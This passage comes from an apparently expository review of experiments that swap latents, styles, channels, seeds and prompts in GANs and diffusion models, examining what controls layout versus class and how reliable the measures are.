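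A low score on any layout measure may mean only that the swap changed nothing. *Eta Inversion* (Kang, Galim and Koo, 2024) compared methods for editing photographs with a new prompt. With one editing technique, a method called EDICT had a structure distance of 0.41, against 6.94 for a basic method (both multiplied by 100), but its pictures matched the new prompt less well. Kang and co-authors warn that a very low distance can indicate too little editing, and that no existing measure covers both structure and faithfulness to the prompt. A swap that changes only the class should therefore give a low layout score and a high class score.

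### Human and model judges

People can judge layout and class separately, but only if the question separates them. For its user studies, *ReFlex* asked which edited picture best fitted the new description while preserving details such as pose, shape and position. People could choose a picture for either reason, so we can't tell from the 2,940 answers which one decided the choice. Measures of overall similarity have the same problem. Song and his co-authors found that LPIPS matched people's choices in NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgments, 71.1% of the time, CLIP 82.3% and DINOv2 85.2%, but we can't tell from these figures which measure tracks layout.

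Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, asked about one aspect at a time. People saw three generated pictures and chose the odd one out in, for example, pose, background or lighting. The dataset has about a million judgements on 24,342 sets of pictures. On the test set, the measures and models agreed with a randomly chosen person this often:

| Judge | Agreement |
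|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim, a measure trained on human choices of overall similarity | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, a model that Wang and colleagues trained on these judgements | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim give the same answer whatever the aspect, which limits how high they can score. A judge that always gave the majority answer would score at least as high as the human figure, so that figure isn't an upper limit. The results are averages over many aspects, so they don't show how well a model judges pose alone.

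How closely a model agrees with people also depends on how the question is asked. In a second test, people and models chose which of two pictures was closer to a reference. For new views of a scene, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 95.1% of the time when it saw all three pictures and chose directly. When it rated each pair from 0 to 10 instead, agreement fell to 47.3%, about chance. A swap experiment usually needs ratings of pairs, so the direct-choice result would overstate how well the model suits it.

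Even TPIPS doesn't fully separate an aspect from the identity of the object. When comparing images by number of objects, it rated two ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other objects. On room layouts, *IDEAL-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between a model judge and average human ratings. But that test compares reconstructions with the scene they are meant to reproduce, so it doesn't show that the judge can compare layouts when the class changes.

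### Changing the seed or one style modifier

A diffusion model's starting noise is generated from a number called the seed, so changing the seed swaps the latent. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of changing the seed with that of a small change to the prompt. They studied how an attacker could recover the prompt behind a published picture by generating candidate pictures and measuring their distance from it. If the seed affects that distance more than the wording does, the attacker needs the seed first.

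They took 1,000 prompts and made three pictures for each: the original, one with the same prompt but a different seed, and one with the same seed but a single style modifier changed (a phrase such as "oil painting" or "cinematic lighting"). They then measured the distance of each altered picture from the original, which gave 1,000 paired comparisons.

| Measure | Median, new seed | Median, new modifier | Ratio |
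|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error between latents | about 1 | about 0.25 | 4 |
| LPIPS | about 0.7 | about 0.4 | 1.75 |
| CLIP distance | about 0.19 | about 0.12 | 1.6 |

The new seed changed the picture more than the new modifier did by all three measures, and a test on the paired differences gave p < 0.0001 for each. The size of the difference varies by measure. Under CLIP the two distributions overlap, and in one of the three example pictures the order is reversed, with a distance of 0.12 for the new seed and 0.22 for the new modifier.

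The latent error doesn't isolate layout, although Mächtle and his co-authors describe it as structural. It compares the compressed versions of two pictures location by location, much as pixel distance does, so a change of colour can raise it as well as a shift in position. LPIPS has a similar bias. The experiment therefore shows that the seed had a larger overall effect than one style modifier, but not that the seed controls layout. It also provides little evidence about class, because the subject of the prompt stayed the same. CLIP distance still rose with a new seed, which is a good reason not to treat it as a pure measure of class.

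The two changes also differ in size, since a new seed replaces all the noise and the new modifier replaces only one phrase. In a follow-up, Mächtle and his co-authors altered the noise gradually. Noise and modifier had about equal effects when the mean squared difference between the old and new noise was 0.1. That difference is 2 for two unrelated seeds, so a twentieth of it was enough to match the effect of one modifier.

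### Checking the measures on hybrids

Most of these measures rely on networks trained on ordinary pictures, and a hybrid may be unlike any of those pictures. A standard classifier assigns one of its labels even if the picture is half koala and half bus, and two classifiers may assign different labels. A segmentation network may not detect the koala, which would count as a large change of layout. Similarity networks can also fail. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that tiny changes, designed to mislead these networks and invisible to people, often reverse their results. Hybrids aren't designed to do this, but a large distance between two of them still needn't correspond to a visible difference.

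The remedy is to test each measure on changes of a known kind. For layout, the experimenter shifts a picture by 5, 10 and 20 pixels. As the shift grows, a layout measure should rise and a class measure should stay near zero. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip at its edge. To avoid this, Ghildyal and Liu cropped the shifted pictures, and Alabau-Bosque and colleagues surrounded each colour picture with mirrored copies of itself.

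Image pairs known to differ only in class are harder to make. One option is to render 3D models of different animals in the same pose, from the same camera. Pictures generated from the same seed with different classes can't be used, because the experiment is meant to test whether the seed fixes the layout.

A measure that works on clean pictures may fail on hybrids, so the experimenter should also shift the hybrids and ask people to label a sample of them. The results give a baseline for each swap score. Suppose the structure distance averages 2.0 for a 20-pixel shift and 1.5 for a known change of class with no shift. If swapping the class embedding then gives a distance of 1.6, the change of class could account for nearly all of it, so the score isn't evidence that the embedding moved anything.

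## What did swaps show in GANs?

Much of the early work on swaps used GANs, which were the leading image generators until diffusion models replaced them in the early 2020s. These experiments generally found that a GAN's early layers control layout and its later layers control texture and colour. The reliability of this finding depends on how each model was trained and what the researchers swapped.

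### Copying styles between faces

Karras and colleagues generated two faces, A and B, from different latents. They divided StyleGAN's 18 layers into three groups by resolution. They made each hybrid by replacing A's styles in one group with B's, so A was the receiver and B the donor.

| Styles copied from B | What came from B | What stayed as in A |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: 4×4 and 8×8 (4 layers) | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses | Colours, lighting, finer facial features |
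| Middle: 16×16 and 32×32 (4 layers) | Smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed | Pose, general face shape, glasses |
| Fine: 64×64 to 1024×1024 (10 layers) | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture | Most other things |

In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the coarse styles mostly controlled the camera's viewpoint. The middle styles selected the furniture, and the fine styles controlled colours and small details of materials. A model trained on cars behaved roughly the same way.

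The size of the grid is probably part of the reason. At 4×4, each cell covers a sixteenth of the picture, so a layer at that resolution can affect the angle of a head but can't place a single hair. The groups' effects still overlap, since both the coarse and middle styles affected the hair.

Karras and his co-authors judged these results by eye and did not measure layout. The training photographs were aligned and cropped so that every face is near the centre. "Layout" here means pose and face shape, and the experiment provides little evidence about position in the frame.

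The styles didn't control all of the layout either. Changing the noise images fed to the layers moved the paws in a model trained on cats, though it didn't change the pose in the model trained on faces.

### Was the separation trained in?

A serious objection to this experiment is that StyleGAN was trained with the same kind of swap. For 90% of the training images, Karras and his co-authors used two latents instead of one, switching from the first to the second at a randomly chosen layer. They called this mixing regularisation and used it to stop the network from relying on a correlation between the styles of neighbouring layers.

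Suppose a generator spreads control of a head's pose over all 18 layers. When the early layers receive one face's styles and the later layers another's, the head might come out half turned. The discriminator would learn to recognise such pictures as fake, so training would push the generator towards controlling pose in a few neighbouring layers. The separation might then result from the training method, and we could learn little from it about GANs in general.

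Karras and his co-authors also trained versions with less mixing or none. For each version, they generated pictures from one to four latents, switching between latents at random layers, and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far the features of a set of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Latents per picture | FID, no mixing in training | FID, 50% of training images mixed | FID, 90% mixed |
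|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Two | 8.22 | 6.10 | 5.11 |
| Three | 12.88 | 8.71 | 6.88 |
| Four | 17.41 | 11.61 | 9.03 |

When the generator was trained without mixing, combining two latents nearly doubled the FID. Karras and his co-authors took this as evidence that mixing makes the effects of the styles more localised. But FID measures realism, so the increase shows only that the hybrids looked less like photographs, and the early layers may still have controlled the pose.

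Another of their measurements supports the objection. The average change in the picture over tiny steps between two values of w rose from 200.5 without mixing to 234.0 with 90% mixing. They suggested that mixing makes it harder for w to encode properties that span several scales. If so, mixing discourages the kind of property that would blur the separation between layers.

A better test is to swap styles in models that were trained without mixing. Three such models came out in 2021 and 2022.

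*FurryGAN* (2022) describes a generator based on StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, that also outputs a mask of the foreground object. In its hybrids, the picture that supplied the styles at 4×4 and 8×8 determined the mask. The mask is useful evidence because it records the object's outline but not its colour.

*GRAM-HD* (2022) describes a generator that can show the same subject from several viewpoints. Its first five layers mainly controlled geometry, and the deeper layers mainly controlled appearance.

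*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) introduced the third model, StyleGAN3, and dropped mixing regularisation to simplify training. In *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues kept the codes for the first two of StyleGAN3's 16 layers fixed and replaced the rest with codes from random faces. All the resulting faces had the same head pose.

However, StyleGAN3's design partly builds this in. The code for the first layer directly sets how far the network shifts and rotates its input grid, and the later layers preserve these changes. The second layer has no such control, so it is more informative. When Alaluf and colleagues changed only the second layer's code, the head tilted, but the face shape and eyes changed too.

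Judging by these three models, early layers control layout even without mixing in training. Mixing probably does make the hybrids look better. When Alaluf and his co-authors gave every layer of StyleGAN3 the code of a different random face, the pictures looked unnatural and attribute classifiers became unreliable. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, did the same with StyleGAN2, which was trained with mixing, and found the pictures only somewhat less natural. They could still analyse 25 attributes, compared with 31 for ordinary pictures. The two generators differ in many other ways, though, so mixing may not be the reason.

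The cleanest comparison would apply the same layout measure to two copies of one generator, one trained with mixing and one without. Karras and his co-authors had such a pair and published its FIDs and some measures of its latent space, but they did not report which layers controlled pose in each copy.

The separation is also incomplete. EG3D, another generator that can change the viewpoint, has a similar design to StyleGAN. *3D-aware Image Generation and Editing with Multi-modal Conditions* (2024) measured how the semantic labels of EG3D hybrids changed as the switch between two codes moved from one layer to the next. An earlier system had assigned the first seven layers to shape and the last seven to appearance, but the measurements and hybrids showed that the first seven also determine some coarse appearance, which the last layers can only refine.

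### Scoring the layers of a scene generator

The early results relied on inspecting hybrid images by eye. *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (Yang, Shen and Zhou, 2019) gave each layer a score. Its main model was a 14-layer StyleGAN that was trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms and produced 256×256 images.

They first generated pictures from 500,000 random codes and scored each one with existing classifiers. To measure layout, they used a network that estimates where the walls of the room meet, and recorded the position of the line between two walls relative to the centre of the picture. Other networks recognised 365 scene categories and 102 attributes, such as indoor lighting. They measured the colour scheme with a histogram of hues.

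For each concept, they took the 2,000 codes with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, n, is the direction in which the concept should become stronger. They then drew 1,000 new codes, moved each one along n, and computed

Δs = average of max( F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0 )

Here F is the classifier's score for the concept, n has length 1, and the step size λ is 2. Each layer's test moved only that layer's code and left the network's other inputs unchanged. The formula treats every decrease as zero, which biases the average upwards.

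This method moves the receiver's own code a fixed distance in a chosen direction, so it isn't quite a swap, because no donor supplies the new value. A high score therefore shows that a layer can change the concept, but not how much of the ordinary variation between pictures comes from that layer. The same step may also be a larger change for one layer's code than for another's.

The second stage of the method is still valuable, because the linear classifiers alone would have been misleading. In a model that generates only bedrooms, even the least accurate classifier, for the attribute "railroad", was right 72.3% of the time, so nearly all the attributes seemed to be present in the code. Moving the code and scoring the new picture showed which attributes the generator could change, such as wood and indoor lighting.

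Yang and his co-authors sorted the layers into four groups. They also altered 500 pictures at different layers and asked 20 people per concept which layers worked best for changing that concept.

| Layers | Resolution | Concept | People choosing these layers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom: first 2 | 4×4 | Layout | 95% |
| Lower: next 4 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Objects | 90% |
| Upper: next 6 | 32×32 to 128×128 | Attributes | 85% |
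| Top: last 2 | 256×256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

The 95% is the share of choices that favoured the bottom layers as the best place to change layout, not the share of the variation in layout that those layers account for. The remaining 5% went to the lower layers. For colour, the other 25% went to the upper layers, so people were less sure about the boundary there.

The boundary for layout also differs from the one in the original StyleGAN experiment. Karras and his co-authors grouped 8×8 with 4×4 as the coarse layers, which controlled pose and viewpoint, while Yang and his co-authors grouped 8×8 with the layers that control objects. The order of the effects is more consistent across the two experiments than the exact layers are.

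In a control experiment, Yang and his co-authors moved the code of the bottom layers in four directions: those for layout, objects, indoor lighting and colour scheme. In all four cases, only the layout changed in the pictures they show. For example, pushing the bottom layers towards another scene category changed the viewpoint at random. The location of the change therefore mattered more than its direction. This rules out the simple explanation that the layout direction changes layout wherever it is applied because it came from a layout measure.

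They also applied the indoor lighting direction at all 14 layers, and the furniture changed along with the light. The furniture stayed the same when they applied the direction only at the upper layers.

To see what changing the category does, they edited 500 images of living rooms to look like bedrooms, and then like dining rooms, and labelled the objects in every image with a segmentation network. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed as they were. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and beds then turned into tables and chairs. In one image, a lamp stayed in the same place after the living room became a bedroom. The edits changed the semantic class and preserved much of the layout, although the model has no class embedding and both category and layout come from the same latent.

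The objection about mixing probably applies here too. Yang and his co-authors used the official bedroom model, whose FID of 2.65 matches that of the bedroom model Karras and colleagues trained with mixing. They trained the other models with the official StyleGAN code. Their layout measure is also limited to indoor scenes, because it needs a line where two walls meet. They couldn't change the layout of a church, for instance.

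Yang and colleagues also analysed a BigGAN that they had trained on photographs of places, but they didn't compare the latent with the class embedding. They divided the model's 12 layers into two groups of six. For attributes, changing the upper six layers worked better than changing the lower six or all 12. They didn't test the category, because the class embedding already supplies it, and they reported no result for layout.

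### Switching channels off and swapping them

A layer contains hundreds of channels, which may do different things, so researchers also intervened on channels directly. *GAN Dissection*, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, is a well-known early example. As Wu and his co-authors describe it, the method uses semantic segmentation to find units (single channels) that control whether certain objects appear, and tests them by ablation, which means switching them off. If switching off a set of units removes the trees from a picture, those units were necessary for drawing them. Switching units on where there was no tree tests whether they are enough to produce one.

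This approach requires labels for the objects. Besserve and colleagues wanted to find groups of channels without any. They did this with their influence maps, which average the change at each pixel. For a set of channels E, the map is

IM(E) = average of | Y(z₁, with the channels E taken from z₂) − Y(z₁) |

where Y(z₁) is the picture from latent z₁. They computed a separate map for every channel in a layer. A channel that affects only the hair, for example, would have a map that is bright around the top of the head.

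They then grouped channels with similar maps. They smoothed each map and set the brightest quarter of its pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. They put the maps in a table with one row per channel and one column per pixel, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a sum of a few patterns. This produced K template maps, and they assigned each channel to the template that contributed most to its map. Since every map has a quarter of its pixels set to 1, the grouping depends on where a channel acts, not how strongly.

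The best-known result comes from a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing and rebuilding pictures, rather than from a GAN. The model was trained on faces, and its channels form three groups, for the background, the face and the hair. To check this, Besserve and his co-authors ran the grouping twice on overlapping sets of channels. More than 90% of the shared channels received the same label both times with three groups, but agreement was considerably lower with four.

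Three groups also worked best in DCGAN, a simple GAN, but they were harder to interpret. One covered the eyes, the mouth and the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including hair and background. In BEGAN, which produces larger pictures, one group controlled the hair, another controlled the nose, mouth and eye contours, and the third controlled the eyelids and face shape.

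In BEGAN, the swaps had a noticeable effect only when they replaced channels from the same group in two successive layers. Besserve and his co-authors thought this was most likely because BEGAN has more layers. Its shortcuts between layers could also be the reason, since they may let some of the receiver's information bypass the swap. In either case, a weak effect from swapping one layer doesn't show that the layer is unimportant.

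The hybrids looked fairly ordinary. The FID between the hybrids and BEGAN's usual pictures was 4% to 10% of the FID between the usual pictures and real photographs.

These groups don't correspond to layout and class. An influence map shows where a picture changes but not how, so a channel that makes hair longer could have nearly the same map as one that makes it darker. The method groups channels by where they change the picture, so we should expect the groups to cover different regions. It is more interesting that some of these regions match recognisable parts, and that we can transfer them without visible seams.

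Wu and his co-authors measured how sensitive each pixel was to the style of each channel in StyleGAN2. They kept the channels whose effect overlapped with the same object or body part in most of 1,000 pictures. In the model of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps passed this test. More than a third of them affected clothes and about a fifth affected hair. Most were in the middle layers and very few were in the early or late ones. The test can't detect channels that turn the whole head or shift the camera, because they change the whole picture. The small number of early-layer channels is therefore compatible with the finding that early layers control layout.

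### Koalas and teddy bears

Besserve and his co-authors also swapped channels between classes in BigGAN-deep. They generated one picture of each class and replaced one group of channels in two successive layers inside the seventh of the 12 blocks. As in BEGAN, this was more effective than swapping channels in a single layer.

Swaps between an ostrich and a cock could change the background while keeping the bird in the foreground much the same. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Another showed an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, against a plain indoor background.

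It is hard to tell from such hybrids what the latent and the class embedding each control. The koala and the teddy bear had different class embeddings, and activations in the seventh block depend on both the embedding and the latent, so swapping them transfers some information from each. The later blocks still get the receiving image's latent and class embedding directly. If the hybrid has a koala's colour, we can't tell whether that came from the swapped channels or from the inputs to the later blocks.

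It is also unclear what class the hybrids belong to. Besserve and his co-authors ran four image classifiers on three randomly chosen koala and teddy bear hybrids, which they described as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings.

| Classifier | First hybrid | Second hybrid | Third hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Koala | Koala | Koala |
| Inception | Koala | Koala | Teddy bear |
| NASNet | Koala | Teddy bear | Teddy bear |
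| Inception-ResNet | Koala | Teddy bear | Koala |

The classifiers agreed on only one of the three hybrids. NASNet labelled two of them as teddy bears, but ResNet labelled all three as koalas, possibly because koalas in its training photographs are usually in trees. Three pictures are too few to rank the classifiers, but they show that a flip rate measured on hybrids can depend heavily on the choice of classifier.

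### Giving each layer of BigGAN its own latent

StyleGAN can combine two pictures layer by layer because every layer has its own style. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, showed that BigGAN-deep can do something similar without any retraining. They gave each block its own latent zᵢ in place of the shared z:

output of block i = Gᵢ(output of block i − 1, zᵢ)

Every block normally receives the same latent, but an experimenter can change the latent from a chosen block onwards while the earlier blocks keep the original.

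In images of a dog and a church, replacing the latent from layer 1 onwards changed the dog's pose, the church's architecture and the backgrounds. Replacing it from layer 8 onwards left the pose and architecture unchanged and made only limited changes to colour and texture. Because the first swap included every layer in the second, the comparison suggests that the pose depends on the latents that the earlier layers receive.

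This is further evidence about the mixing objection, because BigGAN-deep never received different latents at different layers in training. It showed the same order of effects as StyleGAN, but Härkönen and his co-authors found its layers subjectively "more entangled". We would expect roughly this if mixing in training sharpens a separation that exists without it.

*GANSpace* is better known for its method of finding useful directions. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and his co-authors computed w for a million random latents and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which w varies most. In StyleGAN2, one of the strongest directions changed both head rotation and apparent gender when applied to all layers, but mainly rotated the head when applied only to the first three. The same direction can thus have different effects at different layers, much as in the control experiment of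 Yang and his co-authors.

*GANSpace* does not include the matching experiment for class, which would replace the class embedding at some layers while leaving the latent alone. Härkönen and colleagues held the class fixed in each of their BigGAN experiments, and compared classes only by making the same change to the latent in another class.

### The latent and the class embedding

Across these studies, replacing something early in a GAN tends to change pose, viewpoint or shape, while replacing something late tends to change colour and texture. This holds for several architectures, with and without mixing in training. But these results are about layers, and don't show how much of the layout depends on the latent and how much on the class embedding. The StyleGAN experiments can't show this because the model had no class input.

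BigGAN provides some indirect evidence. In *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020) looked for directions in BigGAN's latent space that move an object or change its size. They shifted a generated picture slightly, searched for a latent that reproduced the shifted version, and repeated this in small steps. They then derived the direction from the resulting series of latents. To check it, they generated new pictures along the direction, used another network to mark the most prominent object, and measured that object's centre and area.

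They did this for ten categories of object and could control position and size fairly precisely. Then they combined the data from all ten to learn one common direction for each property, and these directions worked across the categories. The same change to the latent can therefore move objects of different classes, as we would expect if position depends mainly on the latent. *GANSpace* similarly reports that one direction moved the object and another changed the zoom in every class tested.

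The effects of other directions depended on the class. In BigGAN, for example, a direction that made the picture bluer produced winter scenes in some classes and night scenes in others. The latent's effect on appearance can therefore depend on the class embedding.

There is less evidence about the class embedding. *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs* (2019) added random noise to the embeddings of 50 classes. A little noise made almost no difference to the quality or diversity of the pictures. More noise reduced both, and pictures of daisies gradually became unrecognisable, but quality and diversity don't show whether the noise changed where the daisies were in the picture. The results do suggest that an experimenter should replace an embedding with that of another real class, since arbitrary values may break the generator.

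*Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness* (2022) comes closer to a direct comparison. It separates BigGAN's channels into those that respond to the latent and those that respond to different class embeddings, and uses them to edit pictures and blend categories. However, identifying which channels respond to an input does not measure how far that input moves the object.

None of these studies swapped the whole latent and the whole class embedding separately over many pairs and scored both layout and class after each swap. The most direct evidence comes from Brock and colleagues, who changed only the class embedding and found that the pose often stayed the same. They showed a few rows of pictures but did not report how often the pose stayed the same.

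## What does the starting noise of a diffusion model decide, and what does the prompt or class label decide?

The starting noise and the prompt of a diffusion model can each affect both the layout and the content of the image. The common summary that the noise sets the layout and the prompt sets the content is therefore not quite accurate, though it resembles the findings on GANs, where the same change to the latent could move objects of different classes.

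### Changing the seed partway through

If the sampler adds fresh noise after each step, the seed controls that noise as well as the starting grid. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tried to separate the two by starting an image with one seed and switching to another (seeds 0 and 1) early, midway or late in the 40 denoising steps. The first seed determined the content, and the noise from the second had no visible effect.

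They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the DDIM sampler. In its usual deterministic form, DDIM adds no fresh noise, so changing the seed after the start has no effect. If they used this form, the result only confirms how the sampler works and doesn't show which noise the model depends on. With a sampler that does add noise, the later noise can matter a great deal, as the experiments on class below show.

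The rest of the study is better evidence about the starting noise. The experimenters generated about 46 million pictures by combining 22,512 prompts with 1,024 seeds in both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, which makes a picture in a single step and so adds no noise after the starting noise. For simple prompts such as "a red truck" and "a shiny truck", they located the object with a segmentation network and recorded its centre, size and depth. With a given seed, horses stayed in about the same position when the adjective changed, and bowls kept about the same size and depth. Each comparison used only one kind of object, so the results don't show that a seed that puts a horse on the left will also put a bowl there.

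Seeds affected more than layout. Some tended to produce grey pictures whatever the prompt, and others added borders or a pale sky. A classifier was over 99.9% accurate at identifying which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a picture. This shows that seeds leave a consistent trace, but the trace may have little to do with layout. A map of the regions the classifier relied on was hard to interpret.

### Seeds and whether the picture matches the prompt

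Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, studied how seeds affect the arrangement of several objects. They combined eight seeds, eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds to generate 512 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts such as "four apples" with a background setting. For each seed, they averaged the cross-attention maps for the word naming the object. Objects tended to appear in different areas depending on the seed.

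They then compared two seeds on prompts for two objects. Seed 50 tended to place the objects side by side near the centre, with plenty of room, and 14 of its 16 pictures were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into very small areas or left them out, and only 3 of its 16 pictures were correct.

Li and colleagues picked these two seeds as examples, so the gap between them is probably larger than usual. A bigger test used five seeds, with 480 pictures each, and prompts for four objects, which a vision-language model counted. The best seed was right 41.0% of the time and the others between 28.3% and 31.9%. A spread this large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 times. On kinds of object not in this test, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

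The effect also appeared in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Li and colleagues chose the most reliable seeds on one set of prompts and used them on another. This raised counting accuracy from 34.3% to 40.3% in PixArt-α and from 37.5% to 43.0% in Stable Diffusion.

The prompt specifies the number of objects, but whether the image shows that number depends partly on the starting noise. The prompt and the noise therefore interact, and the effect of the word "four" varies with the seed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, likewise attribute failures to match complex prompts mainly to unfavourable starting noise and to errors that go uncorrected during denoising.

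Prompts also constrain layout. For example, "a dove on top of a basketball" specifies how the objects are arranged. Li and colleagues found that seeds that tend to produce vertical arrangements gave more accurate pictures for prompts with "on top of".

A swap score for the noise measures the variance that remains when the prompt is fixed, so it depends on how much the prompt specifies. The koala's position can vary widely with the prompt "a koala", but hardly at all with "a koala in the top left corner" if the model follows the prompt. The same model would therefore get a high noise score for position on one list of prompts and a low score on another. The summary that noise sets the layout works best for prompts that name objects without saying where they are. Mächtle and his co-authors measured a larger effect for seeds than for style modifiers, but for the same reason, this isn't a general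 ratio between noise and prompt.

### Swapping part of the noise in newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2022 and 2023. Many newer ones use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the network sees mixtures of a picture and noise,

mixture = (1 − σ) × picture + σ × noise

and learns the direction that leads from noise to picture. Generation starts at σ = 1 and ends at σ = 0. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, studied four such models: FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

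They split the starting noise into a coarse part, the averages over 2×2 blocks, and a fine part, what remains after subtracting those averages. They resampled one part, kept the other part and the prompt, and generated the picture again in 50 steps. They compared the two runs using the network's estimates of the finished picture during the first steps. From each estimate they subtracted the average over many seeds for the same prompt, which leaves only what is specific to the seed.

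Redrawing the fine part gave a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 between the old and new estimates across the four models. Redrawing the coarse part gave a similarity within 0.04 of zero, about as expected for unrelated noise. The coarse part contains a quarter of the random numbers but determines nearly all of the early composition that varies between seeds.

So the starting noise still matters in newer models, at least for a fixed prompt. The experiment can't measure how much of the composition the prompt determines, because the subtraction removes whatever all the seeds share. The similarity also compares the estimates location by location, so it mixes position with colour, much as pixel distance does.

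Duan and colleagues also measured how early the composition settles. They split the estimates into five bands, from the coarsest patterns to the finest, and compared each band with the same band of the finished picture. In FLUX.1-dev, the two coarsest bands reached a similarity of 0.5 while σ was above 0.95, the next two while it was above 0.9, and the finest only once it was below 0.87. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place at σ ≈ 0.97, and an orb had appeared in her hand by about 0.9, when the mixture was still 90% noise.

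The coarse bands settle first because they vary more between seeds. Their variance per coefficient is 100 to 1,000 times that of the finest band, so they stand out from the noise sooner. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) cites a similar explanation for natural images in general, where fine patterns are much weaker than coarse ones, so a little noise hides them.

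Even with the same noise and the same prompt, the picture depends on the number of steps. Duan and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how far various FLUX.1-dev pictures were from the standard 50-step picture:

| What changed | LPIPS distance from the 50-step picture |
|---|---|
| 100 steps, same noise | 0.20 |
| 50 steps, different noise | 0.58 |
| 4 steps, same noise | 0.62 |

The four-step picture was further away than a picture from different noise. Blur accounts for some of this distance, but when Duan and colleagues shrank the pictures to reduce its effect, two-step pictures were still further away than pictures from different noise.

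To find out where the few-step runs went wrong, they replaced the half-finished picture in a few-step run near σ = 0.9 with the one from the 50-step run and let it continue. This reduced the final distance by 25% to 52%, so a large part of the difference arose in the first one or two steps. A swap experiment therefore has to keep the number of steps fixed, and results from 50 steps may not apply to four.

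### Directions in the space of noise

The starting noise consists of thousands of random numbers, and no direction in that space is more likely than any other. But some changes to the noise affect the picture's meaning much more than others. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, give a geometric explanation. They describe generation as two maps in a row. The first, Ψ, turns the noise z into a picture. The second, π, turns the picture into a vector that represents its meaning, such as its CLIP or DINO features. Together they give

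Φ(z) = π(Ψ(z))

For a small change Δz, the meaning changes by about JΔz, where J is the matrix of derivatives of Φ at z. The deterministic sampler is locally reversible, so Ψ discards no information, but π gives many different pictures nearly the same vector. If meaning can vary in only k independent ways and the noise has d dimensions, J maps d − k independent directions to zero. Moving the noise a short way in one of these directions changes the picture but hardly changes its meaning. For example, if the noise had 10,000 numbers and the meaning depended only on z₁ + z₂ and z₃, k would be 2 and 9,998 independent directions would leave the meaning unchanged.

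The theory assumes that k is much smaller than d, which is plausible because feature vectors usually contain far fewer numbers than the noise. How strongly the effect on meaning is concentrated still needs testing. Yan and colleagues turned the noise vector slightly, keeping its length fixed, in 32 random directions and in the direction of the prompt residual. The residual is the difference between the network's estimates with and without the prompt, near the start of denoising. In FLUX, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, the residual direction changed the meaning 2.0 to 2.5 times as much as the average random direction, and more than any of the random ones.

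So the directions do differ, but a ratio of 2 is modest if only a small subspace matters. If meaning depended equally on only 1% of the dimensions, a random direction would have about a tenth of its length in that subspace, so a small step entirely within the subspace should have about ten times the effect of a random step of the same size. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the residual is only a stand-in for the most sensitive directions, so the true contrast may be larger. In another test, they probed six random directions at a time and found that all six had largely independent effects. This suggests that k is at least about six but sets no upper limit.

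"Meaning" here largely leaves out where the subject is. CLIP vectors change little when a subject moves, so a noise direction that hardly affects them could still move the koala across the frame. The theory helps explain why some seeds match the prompt better than others, but it doesn't show that most of the noise is irrelevant to layout.

The sensitive directions also seem to depend on the prompt. When Yan and colleagues pushed the noise along the residual of the matching prompt, FLUX more often generated the objects, arrangement or readable text described in the prompt. Pushing the noise along the residual of an unrelated prompt, or in a random direction, didn't do this reliably. So the noise and the prompt interact in FLUX, as they did in the older models that Li and colleagues tested.

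### Switching the prompt during denoising

Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed the prompt partway through denoising in Stable Diffusion, using 50 steps and the same starting noise throughout. In one example, they changed "balls" in the prompt "Two balls on the street" to "pyramids" and then to "fluffies" as denoising went on.

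| Steps | Word in the prompt | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 or so | Balls | Layout and background |
| Next 10 or so | Pyramids | Shape of the objects |
| Last 34 or so | Fluffies | Texture and other fine detail |

The result was a pair of fluffy pyramids, arranged like the balls in the picture that used "balls" throughout. This is good evidence that the prompt affects layout, because if the noise alone set the layout, changing the word in the first few steps would not move the objects. Duan and colleagues found a compatible result in newer models, where withholding guidance in the early steps changed which picture the model was heading towards.

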